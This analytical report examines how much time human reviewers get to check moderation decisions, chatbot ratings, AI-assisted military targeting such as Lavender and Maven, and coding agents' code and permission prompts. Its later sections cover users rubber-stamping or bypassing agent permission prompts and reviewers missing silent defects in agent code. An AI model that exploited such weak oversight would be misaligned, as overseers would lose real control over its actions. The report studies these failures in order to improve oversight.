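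Weekly scores are also noisy. If an analyst checks 50 posts a week, a moderator needs at least 49 agreements to reach 98 percent. Someone whose true agreement rate is exactly 98 percent will fall short by chance about one week in four. Seeded errors would measure correctness better if several experts had first agreed on the right answers.

### Posts per moderator

Dividing a platform's workload by its staff can give a misleading estimate of the time reviewers get per decision. In 2020, users and software reported more than three million items a day on Facebook, and about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. That works out to about 200 items per person per day, or 280 per working day if everyone worked five days a week. Each item would then get about 100 seconds, twice Sama's later target.

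That result is probably too generous. The three million reports cover only Facebook, while the 15,000 moderators also worked on Instagram. Software may have settled some reports, though other posts may have needed more than one review. An average for the whole company also hides shortages in particular languages. Facebook supported more than 100 languages, but its moderators understood only a little over 50. During the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, at most a few moderators spoke Burmese, so spare capacity in English or Spanish would have helped little there.

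Barrett applies Zuckerberg's 10 percent error rate to the three million items and gets 300,000 mistakes a day. The estimate gives a sense of scale, but it assumes that moderators decided every reported item and that the rate applied to all of them. It also gives a wrongly deleted joke the same weight as a death threat left online.

The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms to report twice a year how many people moderate content in each official EU language, how the platforms use automation, and how accurate that automation is. They must also publish how many complaints they receive about their decisions and how many decisions they reverse. These reports can help identify languages with very few moderators, but they don't give the time per decision. The median times the law requires run from a notice or complaint to the platform's decision, so they include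 the wait in the queue.

The reports don't provide the right number of decisions for calculating workload, either. For posts that a platform finds itself, the law requires the platform to report how many restrictions, such as removals, it imposed. If a moderator reviews a flagged post and leaves it up, that review may not be counted. Suppose a platform reports 400 moderators for one language and two million restrictions in six months, 95 percent of them automatic. People then imposed 100,000 restrictions, or about two per moderator per working day. This doesn't mean that each took four hours, because the moderators also reviewed posts they left up, and they may have handled posts from outside the EU or from the company's other services. A moderator who speaks three languages may also be included in the staff count for each.

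Reversal rates require similar care. If users appeal 40,000 of those two million restrictions and win 12,000 appeals, the platform has reversed 30 percent of the appealed decisions and 0.6 percent of all restrictions. Neither figure is the error rate because, as with Cigna's denials, few people appeal and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Both figures also leave out harmful posts that stayed up. Users can complain when a platform rejects their report, but complaints don't reveal posts that nobody noticed. An auditor would learn more from a blind second review of a random sample that includes posts left up.

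### When software takes the easier posts

Meta has moved much of this work from people to AI. In 2025 it ended a contract with Telus in Barcelona, which affected 2,059 workers, according to a Spanish union quoted in Báo Gia Lai's *Meta cắt giảm hơn 2.000 nhân viên kiểm duyệt nội dung*. The article also cites Meta as saying that AI already did about 90 percent of moderation work. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that Meta moved about half of its human moderation requests to language models in 2025 and planned to exceed 90 percent for some types of content. Meta's figure of about 90 percent and the Financial Times's figure of about half can both be right if the first covers all moderation and the second covers only work that would otherwise have gone to people.

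In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors over the next few years, once AI consistently outperformed its existing methods (Social Media Today, *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*). People would still review complex cases (The Tech Portal, *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors*, 2026), including appeals against disabled accounts and referrals to the police (Mediafax, *Cine va decide ce este permis pe Facebook și Instagram*).

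When software takes over the easy posts, the remaining moderators need more time per post, even if the company needs fewer of them. If 900 of 1,000 posts are easy and take 30 seconds each, and the other 100 are hard and take 230 seconds each, the average is 50 seconds. Once software takes all the easy posts, the moderators' average rises to 230 seconds, and a manager who keeps the 50-second target leaves each hard post with less than a quarter of the time it used to get.

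Staff cuts can have the same effect without any target. In this example, the software handles 90 percent of the posts, but those posts took up only 54 percent of the moderators' working time. If the company lays off half its moderators, the rest have 250 seconds for each hard post, which is enough. If it lays off two thirds, they have 167 seconds, and the capacity ratio is about 1.4. The share of posts that AI handles is therefore a poor guide to how many moderators a company can lay off.

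Parts of Meta seem to have made cuts of about this size. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports that layoffs shrank some moderation groups by half or two thirds. Employees described "skeleton teams" and said that AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of accounts on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. That rise doesn't measure AI errors, because some of it could reflect more people contacting the group or changes in what users posted.

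Meta says its language models make 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and catch 10 percent more violations. If people are wrong on 10 percent of posts, a 13 percent reduction would lower that to 8.7 percent, which is an improvement but still leaves 261,000 mistakes in three million decisions. An outsider would also need to know who decided which answers were mistakes and whether the human moderators in the comparison had 50 seconds or five minutes per decision. Average accuracy could improve while the models did worse in a language with few users.

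### People who rate AI answers

Other contractors judge text that AI systems produce. They compare two answers or score one for qualities such as helpfulness, and developers use their ratings to train or evaluate the system. Like moderators, they apply a long set of rules quickly, but checking whether an answer is true can take far longer than choosing a score.

In a Bloomberg investigation, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported that some of Google's raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer. An average reader needs just over two minutes to read two answers of 250 words each. That leaves less than a minute to check the facts and apply the guidelines. The guidelines included an example about the dose of a drug for high blood pressure, and six contract workers told Alba they had to assess such subjects without specific expertise.

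Three minutes may be enough for a narrower task. Under the guidelines, raters had to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a "quick web search", and judging helpfulness did not require rigorous fact-checking. Google said that some raters who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. If so, the deadline is more reasonable, but a developer can't treat a high helpfulness score as evidence that somebody checked the answer.

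The companies and workers also disagreed about who was responsible for the time pressure. Ed Stackhouse, who rated answers for the contractor Appen, said that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that its suppliers set working conditions, including hours and tasks. Appen did not respond to Alba's questions. As with Meta and Sama, the company that uses the judgments may not be the one that sets the time limits.

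The number of people doing this work is uncertain. The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through seven to ten contractors. One of them, GlobalLogic, declined to comment. Goreja (2025), citing WIRED, reported that more than 200 people who worked on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning, and that some feared they had trained their replacements.

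### How a hurried rating can train a model

In a common training method, raters see two answers, A and B, and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to give each answer a score r. The usual formula is

P(raters prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The more often raters prefer answer A to answer B, the further A's score rises above B's. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The formula treats a choice that took ten seconds the same as one that took ten minutes.

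If hurried raters guess at random, more data can partly compensate. Suppose 90 percent of careful raters prefer the better answer. If half of all ratings become random guesses, the better answer still wins 70 percent of the time, though the difference in scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85.

Hurried raters do more damage if they lean towards the wrong answer. Suppose A is fluent and false, and B is plain and true. Careful raters choose B 90 percent of the time, but those without time to check the facts choose it only 40 percent of the time because A sounds better. If a share h of the ratings is hurried, B wins with probability

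0.9(1 − h) + 0.4h

This falls to one half when h is 80 percent. Above that level, the reward model learns to score the false answer higher, and collecting more ratings of the same kind only makes it more confident. The percentages are invented, but they show why a developer should check both how many mistakes raters make under a deadline and what kind.

It is unclear whether this happened with Bard. Google told Alba that it collected ratings on a sliding scale to get more precise feedback for improving its models. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output" and were only one of several ways it promoted accuracy. Ratings can still affect the output indirectly if engineers use them to choose between two versions of a model.

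Meta trained its moderation models on past reviewers' decisions, according to The Decoder. Combining decisions from many moderators can cancel out one person's slips, which may partly explain why the models make fewer mistakes than people in Meta's tests, but it can't remove a mistake that most moderators made for the same reason. If moderators approved videos after 15 seconds and Meta trained on those approvals, a video with incitement an hour in would be labelled acceptable in the training data. To prevent this, Meta would have to leave out such approvals or have someone watch the videos to the end.

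## Judging how long people get to approve military targets

Moderation contractors time their staff, and some of those times have reached the press. Armed forces publish almost no data on how long their reviewers take. They announce how many targets they have found or hit, and occasionally an officer describes his own work to a journalist. Before using this material to judge a review, an auditor has to know which step of the process each figure refers to.

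### From detection to strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how American soldiers practise targeting. They look for possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign each to a unit that can hit it, and fire.

Four steps in this sequence call for judgment. *Nomination* is putting something forward as a possible target, and *identification* is establishing what or who it is. In the *legal and collateral-damage review*, lawyers and trained staff assess whether the law of war permits an attack and how many civilians it would probably harm. *Approval* is a commander's decision to strike.

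Software has sped up some of these steps more than others. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which a program scanned satellite images and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the target, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. An old tank in an exercise presumably raised no hard legal question, so the exercise mostly tested finding the target and passing on the order.

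During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in identifying the people inside. Faster detection helps prevent such mistakes only if somebody spends the time saved on identification.

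The best-known figures on AI targeting refer to several different steps.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 37,000 people in Gaza | People a system marked as suspected militants | Anonymous officers |
| About 20 seconds per person in Gaza | One source's usual check before authorising a bombing | One anonymous source |
| 1,000 an hour, US Army | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | A goal |
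| 1,000 and later 5,000 a day, Maven | Targets "processed" | A journalist's reporting |
| 1,000 in 24 hours, Iran | Targets struck | US announcement |
| 11,000 by day 32, Iran | Targets struck | US announcement |

None of the counts gives the number of targets that a person reviewed, or the number that a person rejected.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The 20-second figure comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call released in April 2024. Abraham's sources said that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence or why the system had chosen each person. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source compares the human role to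 a "rubber stamp" and describes spending about 20 seconds on each person, just to make sure the target was male. Common Dreams quotes another passage, in which a source called B. says that verification took "just a few seconds".

Twenty seconds may well be enough to tell from a photograph or a recording whether someone is a man, but that reveals very little about whether he is a militant. The sources said that about 10 percent of the people marked were errors, meaning they did not belong to Hamas's military wing. Suppose one in ten of those wrongly marked people is a woman. Out of every 100 names, the check would remove one wrong name and leave nine among the remaining 99, so the share of errors would fall from 10 percent to 9.1 percent. An officer who spent an hour on the same question would do no better. The main fault is that the reviewers did not have to check whether the person was a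 militant, which was the thing most likely to be wrong, and the short time is a result of that.

The 10 percent error rate apparently came from a random sample of Lavender's predictions. According to Ynetnews, the sources said that the intelligence unit checked the sample and found 90 percent of the predictions accurate, after which the army approved the system's extensive use. Few of the review desks described so far had measured how often the items they reviewed were wrong. If the 10 percent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The army did not necessarily attack everyone marked, so this is not a count of people killed. The estimate also depends on the size of the sample and on how strictly the unit defined a militant. With a sample of 300 names, for example, the margin of error would put the number between about 2,400 and 5,000.

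A known error rate of 10 percent is a strong reason to check each name carefully, and the army probably had time to do so. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take 206 hours, or about 26 eight-hour days for one officer. At an assumed half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, or 23 working days for 100 analysts. The army may not have had 100 analysts to spare in the first weeks of a war, but it could still have examined each name before approving a strike on that person's home and left the rest of the list for later.

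All of this depends on anonymous sources. Progressive Hub, which reposted part of the investigation, describes them as six intelligence officers who served during the war and worked with these systems directly. The 20-second figure is one source's description of their own habit, not an average for the army.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected the account in a statement to The Guardian. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described what they did. It also matters whether anyone else vetted the target after the officer's 20 seconds. Ten more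 minutes each from a lawyer and a commander would count if they checked whether the man was a militant, but not if they considered only how many neighbours the bomb would kill, because that would not correct a mistaken identity.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. I think an audit is warranted, because the officers' account is credible but not precise enough to rely on alone.

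### The thousand decisions an hour

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force, used a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon to develop the Maven Smart System, software that marks possible targets on a map and passes strike requests up the chain of command. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped firing units would eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

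Later descriptions changed the meaning of the 1,000-an-hour figure. The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* is about targets, but the article quotes a goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* says that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets for strikes per hour. That describes what the software can already propose, while the original figure was a hope about human decisions, many of them refusals.

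If the figure of 1,000 decisions an hour is taken literally, a single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people split the decisions, they would have 72 seconds for each, or 36 if two people checked every target. The number 20 comes from Probasco's comparison of staff, in which about 20 people using the Maven system in exercises matched the performance of the targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. She doesn't say that these 20 people could also make 1,000 decisions an hour, so the 72 seconds is only an illustration.

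Much of the old work was clerical, so the staffing comparison doesn't mean that each target gets a hundredth of the human attention it used to get. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Maven, said people used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Three percent of 2,000 people's time equals the work of 60 full-time analysts, so an army could drop most of the staff without losing any analysis.

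But 20 is only a third of 60, so if Cukor's percentages apply to the 2003 cell and both cells handle the same number of targets, human analysis per target must have fallen by at least two thirds. Either software does the rest or nobody does. This estimate is rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely and a wartime staff does work that an exercise doesn't require. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. Establishing that would require comparing how many wrong targets each cell approved, because a newer cell could match an older one's speed with less rigour.

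The volume of satellite images is a good argument for letting software search them first. CSIS cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts. People were never going to look at most of those images, so if a program picks out a few hundred, analysts could give each of those more attention than before. Whether they do depends on how many images the program picks out and how many people review them.

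Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). CSIS also cites a fivefold gain in targeting speed, which it attributes to an anonymous official in her book, and this may be the same claim. "Process" could mean anything from drawing a box around a truck to preparing a complete proposal for a strike, so the 5,000 figure is not a count of approvals or attacks.

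Manson also describes an artillery targeter who distrusted the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. He was probably confirming detections that a commander still had to approve. He may have been right to accept them, since a reviewer should accept nearly everything if nearly everything is correct. But his account shows how an early step can become a formality while a later one still looks like a decision. A commander who sees that a soldier has confirmed a target may reasonably assume that the soldier examined it.

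### Strike rates in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military said it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and by day 32 the American total was 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. That is an average of about 344 targets a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. In early April, Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the total had passed 12,000.

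CSIS describes the number of strikes on the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven system. Manson, more cautiously, says that AI was not the only reason for the thousand strikes. Staff can also choose and study fixed targets, such as air bases, months before a war, so the opening rate may reflect how fast a military can launch weapons more than how fast people can approve targets. The number of targets that officers found during the fighting would be more informative, but the published totals don't count those separately.

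The military says people keep control. A later CSET report quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the Middle East, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He added that AI can reduce processes that took hours or days to seconds, but did not specify whether those seconds cover collecting data, confirming a target or approving a strike. A commander makes the final decisions whether he signs a list of 200 targets at once or studies each one for an hour, so Cooper's assurance doesn't establish how much review each target gets.

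Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System, has made the boldest productivity claims. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks of the Iran war. At 160 working hours a month, the earlier planning took 48 to 96 person-hours per target. One person working 80 hours over the two weeks would have had 2.4 minutes per target, or about 5 minutes with 12-hour days and no days off.

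Sankar was promoting a product, and he offered no records to check his comparison against. Other people may have identified and reviewed the same targets. But if his description is accurate, it raises the question of who did that work and how long they took. Saving 48 hours would be an improvement if people had spent that time copying information between systems, but it might not be if they had spent it checking for civilians.

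The deadliest known error of the campaign has raised that question in public. An American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Democracy Now! reported that on 31 March the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven had played a role. Neither the system's part nor the time spent on approval had been established by then. The pace of the war doesn't prove that rushed review caused the error, because a reviewer whose file listed the school as a military building could have read it for an hour and still approved the strike. An investigation would have to find out which step introduced the mistake, what evidence the later reviewers saw, and whether they had time to look for anything else.

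Six months later, on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Their warning fits findings from laboratory studies of people who confirm a machine's suggestions, but it is an expert judgment and includes no measurement of how long officers take to approve targets.

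### What the Somalia figures can show

In November 2026 Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, published Shabibi's comparison of American strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
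|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from an increase in deaths per strike, which one would expect if reviewers were letting more mistakes through.

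That increase is uncertain, though. About 9 of the earlier strikes and at least 31 of the later ones harmed civilians. If the later count is 31, the share of strikes that harmed civilians rose by 6 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 17. A few strikes with many victims could also have changed the average number of deaths.

Policy also changed in the same period. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians (The Intercept, 2020). Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the changes moved approval away from the White House and let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. These changes loosened the review regardless of the software.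 Strikes rose sharply again, to 144, in the first year of Trump's second term, more than seven years after Maven arrived, which suggests that policy can increase strikes without new technology.

Shabibi acknowledges such influences and says the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is fair, but the same figures don't show that it increased harm per strike. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but its statement included no data from Somalia or anywhere else.

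A better comparison would start in March 2017, so that the looser rules applied both before and after Maven arrived. That would leave only about nine months of strikes before Maven, probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Researchers could add a second country where the rules loosened at the same time and Maven came later. The best evidence would be the military's own record of which strikes began with an AI detection, matched with how long each reviewer had the case open.

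### What the public numbers leave out

ProPublica knew how many claims each Cigna doctor had denied, so dividing working hours by that number gave a firm upper limit on the average time per claim. For military targets, no outsider knows how many people share the work. The table shows how much the time per target depends on the number of reviewers, assuming that each works eight hours and that only one person reviews each target.

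| Reviewers on duty each day | 5,000 targets processed a day | 1,000 targets struck a day | 344 targets struck a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 seconds | 29 seconds | 84 seconds |
| 20 | 1 minute 55 seconds | 9 minutes 36 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 200 | 19 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 4 hours 39 minutes |

Even at 5,000 targets a day, 200 reviewers could look seriously at each one, but 20 could do little more than glance at them. Figures for Maven's overall use don't show how many people are allowed to approve targets. Manson counted more than 25,000 accounts, while CSIS inferred about 80,000 users from Palantir's claims about growth.

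The strike columns aren't true upper limits, either. Reviewers may have spent many more hours on targets they approved before the war. But they also spent time on targets they rejected, which aren't counted in the strikes, so the time per decision could be shorter than the table suggests.

Elapsed times are easy to misread too. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one case from 2022, Ukrainian forces hit what the United States had identified as a Russian missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans passed on its location. Those 18 minutes include sending the message, preparing the weapon and waiting, so they don't show how long the decision took.

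The missing figures should not be hard for the military to collect. The Maven system handles a target from detection to the strike order, so it could log when each person opened a case and what they decided. Organisers of the Scarlet Dragon exercises know what every practice target really is. They could add ambulances or civilian trucks that the software has mislabelled as military vehicles, then measure how many the soldiers reject at 100 decisions an hour and at 1,000.

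## Judging approvals of AI-written code and AI agents' actions

Software companies keep better approval records than armed forces publish. Their systems log each proposed code change, who approved it and when, so an auditor with access can count the decisions and the people making them. The logs often leave out how long the reviewer spent reading.

A person can approve the work of a *coding agent*, an AI system that writes and runs programs, at two points. During the work, the agent stops before certain actions, such as running a command that could delete files, and shows a *permission prompt* that the user accepts or refuses. When the code is finished, someone submits it as a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues can read and comment on before the company merges it into the main program. A prompt usually concerns one command and holds up the agent until the user answers, while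 a pull request may contain hundreds of lines and wait for days.

### Twice the output, twice the load

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced the results in the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of them as AI-written.

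The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. The table applies these shares to 100 pull requests before the increase and to the corresponding 310 after it.

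| Human review | Before (of 100) | After (of 310) |
|---|---|---|
| Review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

The number of reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three a month throughout. Almost nine in ten of the 210 additional pull requests therefore got a silent approval or no human review at all. The 146 silent approvals aren't necessarily rubber stamps, because a reviewer may have read the code carefully and found nothing to mention. The 99 pull requests without human review are easier to judge. Some of them reflect a deliberate choice, because late in the period the company began to let AI review and automatic approval replace human review for some changes.

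He and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent reading. If reviewers' total hours stayed the same, their time per pull request halved. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so a reviewer who used to spend 20 minutes on a typical one would have had 10 minutes for one 1.7 times as long. The study reports that AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a final outcome than other changes of similar size by the same author. But this is elapsed time, so it doesn't show that anyone read them more carefully.

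Reviewers don't seem to have singled out AI-written code for less attention. Within the same author's work in the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9 percent more human comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider study of 224 organisations, found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. The gap may arise because some contributors get less review for everything they submit.

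That study also found fewer human comments per thousand lines for every kind of pull request. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, but wordier code would also lower the number of comments per line. The measured fall in review rates also depends on which organisations and projects are counted. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. In a fixed set of active projects, it fell only to about 40 percent. A manager comparing review rates from two years should therefore check that both include the same projects.

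*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites one developer who describes even steeper growth, from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. At an assumed reading speed of 300 lines an hour, reviewing that one developer's code would take 33 to 67 hours a week.

### What flat revert rates show

The company's merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, stayed level or fell slightly. A manager could take these figures as proof that quality held up with less human review.

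The revert rate can stay steady while reviewers catch fewer faults, because developers revert a change only if they notice a problem and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty each year. In the first year, reviewers catch 50, and developers later revert 20 of the 50 that got through. In the second year, reviewers catch only 20, so 80 get through. If developers again revert 20, the revert rate is still about 2 percent, but the faults left in the program have doubled from 30 to 60. Developers could easily notice a smaller share in the second year, because fewer of them have read the code. They may also prefer to have an AI write a quick repair, which wouldn't count as a revert.

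Quality may really have held. The AI reviewers may have caught faults that people used to catch, or the newer models may have made fewer mistakes. Most of the human comments that disappeared may also have been about style, in which case losing them would let few extra faults through.

He and colleagues checked whether AI-written changes were followed by more bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging one not written by AI, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The test compares AI-written code with other code, so it doesn't show whether lightly reviewed code did worse than thoroughly reviewed code.

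The study's results on bug fixes are less reassuring. In its model, bug fixes per developer at the April 2026 level of AI use were 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been repairing new faults, or clearing old ones because AI made repairs easier. The researchers couldn't tell which, because they had no records of reported bugs. They conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly, and I think the data support no more than that. The company would learn more from a blind second review of merged changes, including those that nobody had reviewed.

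Review also spreads knowledge of the program among colleagues, and a revert rate wouldn't show whether that knowledge was being lost. The assurance case study cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people finish a task but left them understanding less of the code. The people who had used agents largely lost their advantage when they had to extend the program without them. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), a project on supervising coding agents, 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review.

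### Confident reviewers and silent defects

A controlled experiment shows how often people miss such bugs even when they have time to look. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it failed the automatic checks, with a message that revealed the problem. In the other two, it contained a *silent defect*, a fault the checks didn't catch. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, and participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent for as long as they liked.

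They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had found the defect, so an auditor learns very little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect after finding it, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have prevented the misses. Both times also include instructing the agent, but nearly six minutes on a single function is still long enough that haste can't explain every miss. Some participants ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

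Programming skill mattered more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners in Python, the programming language used, fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. A company that assigns reviews to whoever uses the agent most may be choosing on the wrong basis.

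One self-rating was somewhat informative. When participants said they had checked more thoroughly than they usually did, they had generally spent longer and were more likely to have found the defect. Comparing these ratings between people was useless because some simply gave higher scores than others.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed greatly in difficulty. Participants also improved from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Everyone got this feedback, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from practice.

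Professional reviewers who know the program well might do better than these participants, who were mostly intermediate programmers with an average age of 25. But two thirds of the tasks started with faulty code, and people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. Measuring only handling time would therefore have made the new screen look like a success.

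### How often users say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 percent and suggests that many people approve prompts by reflex. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they evidently do refuse requests when they consider them.

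The 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of them. An automated reviewer refused 7 of those 720, about 1 percent. If 1 percent were also the true share of bad commands in Claude Code, a user who refuses 3 percent would be refusing too many.

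The approval rate also leaves out the prompts that users have switched off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the program not to ask again about a class of commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. An auditor who sees few approvals in a log should check whether the agent did little or the user stopped it from asking.

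Experienced users approve less by hand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the beginning. Stepping in afterwards also can't prevent damage that happens before the user notices a problem, such as the deletion of a database.

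The best evidence on whether users read approval prompts comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. During a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one prompt whose text the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

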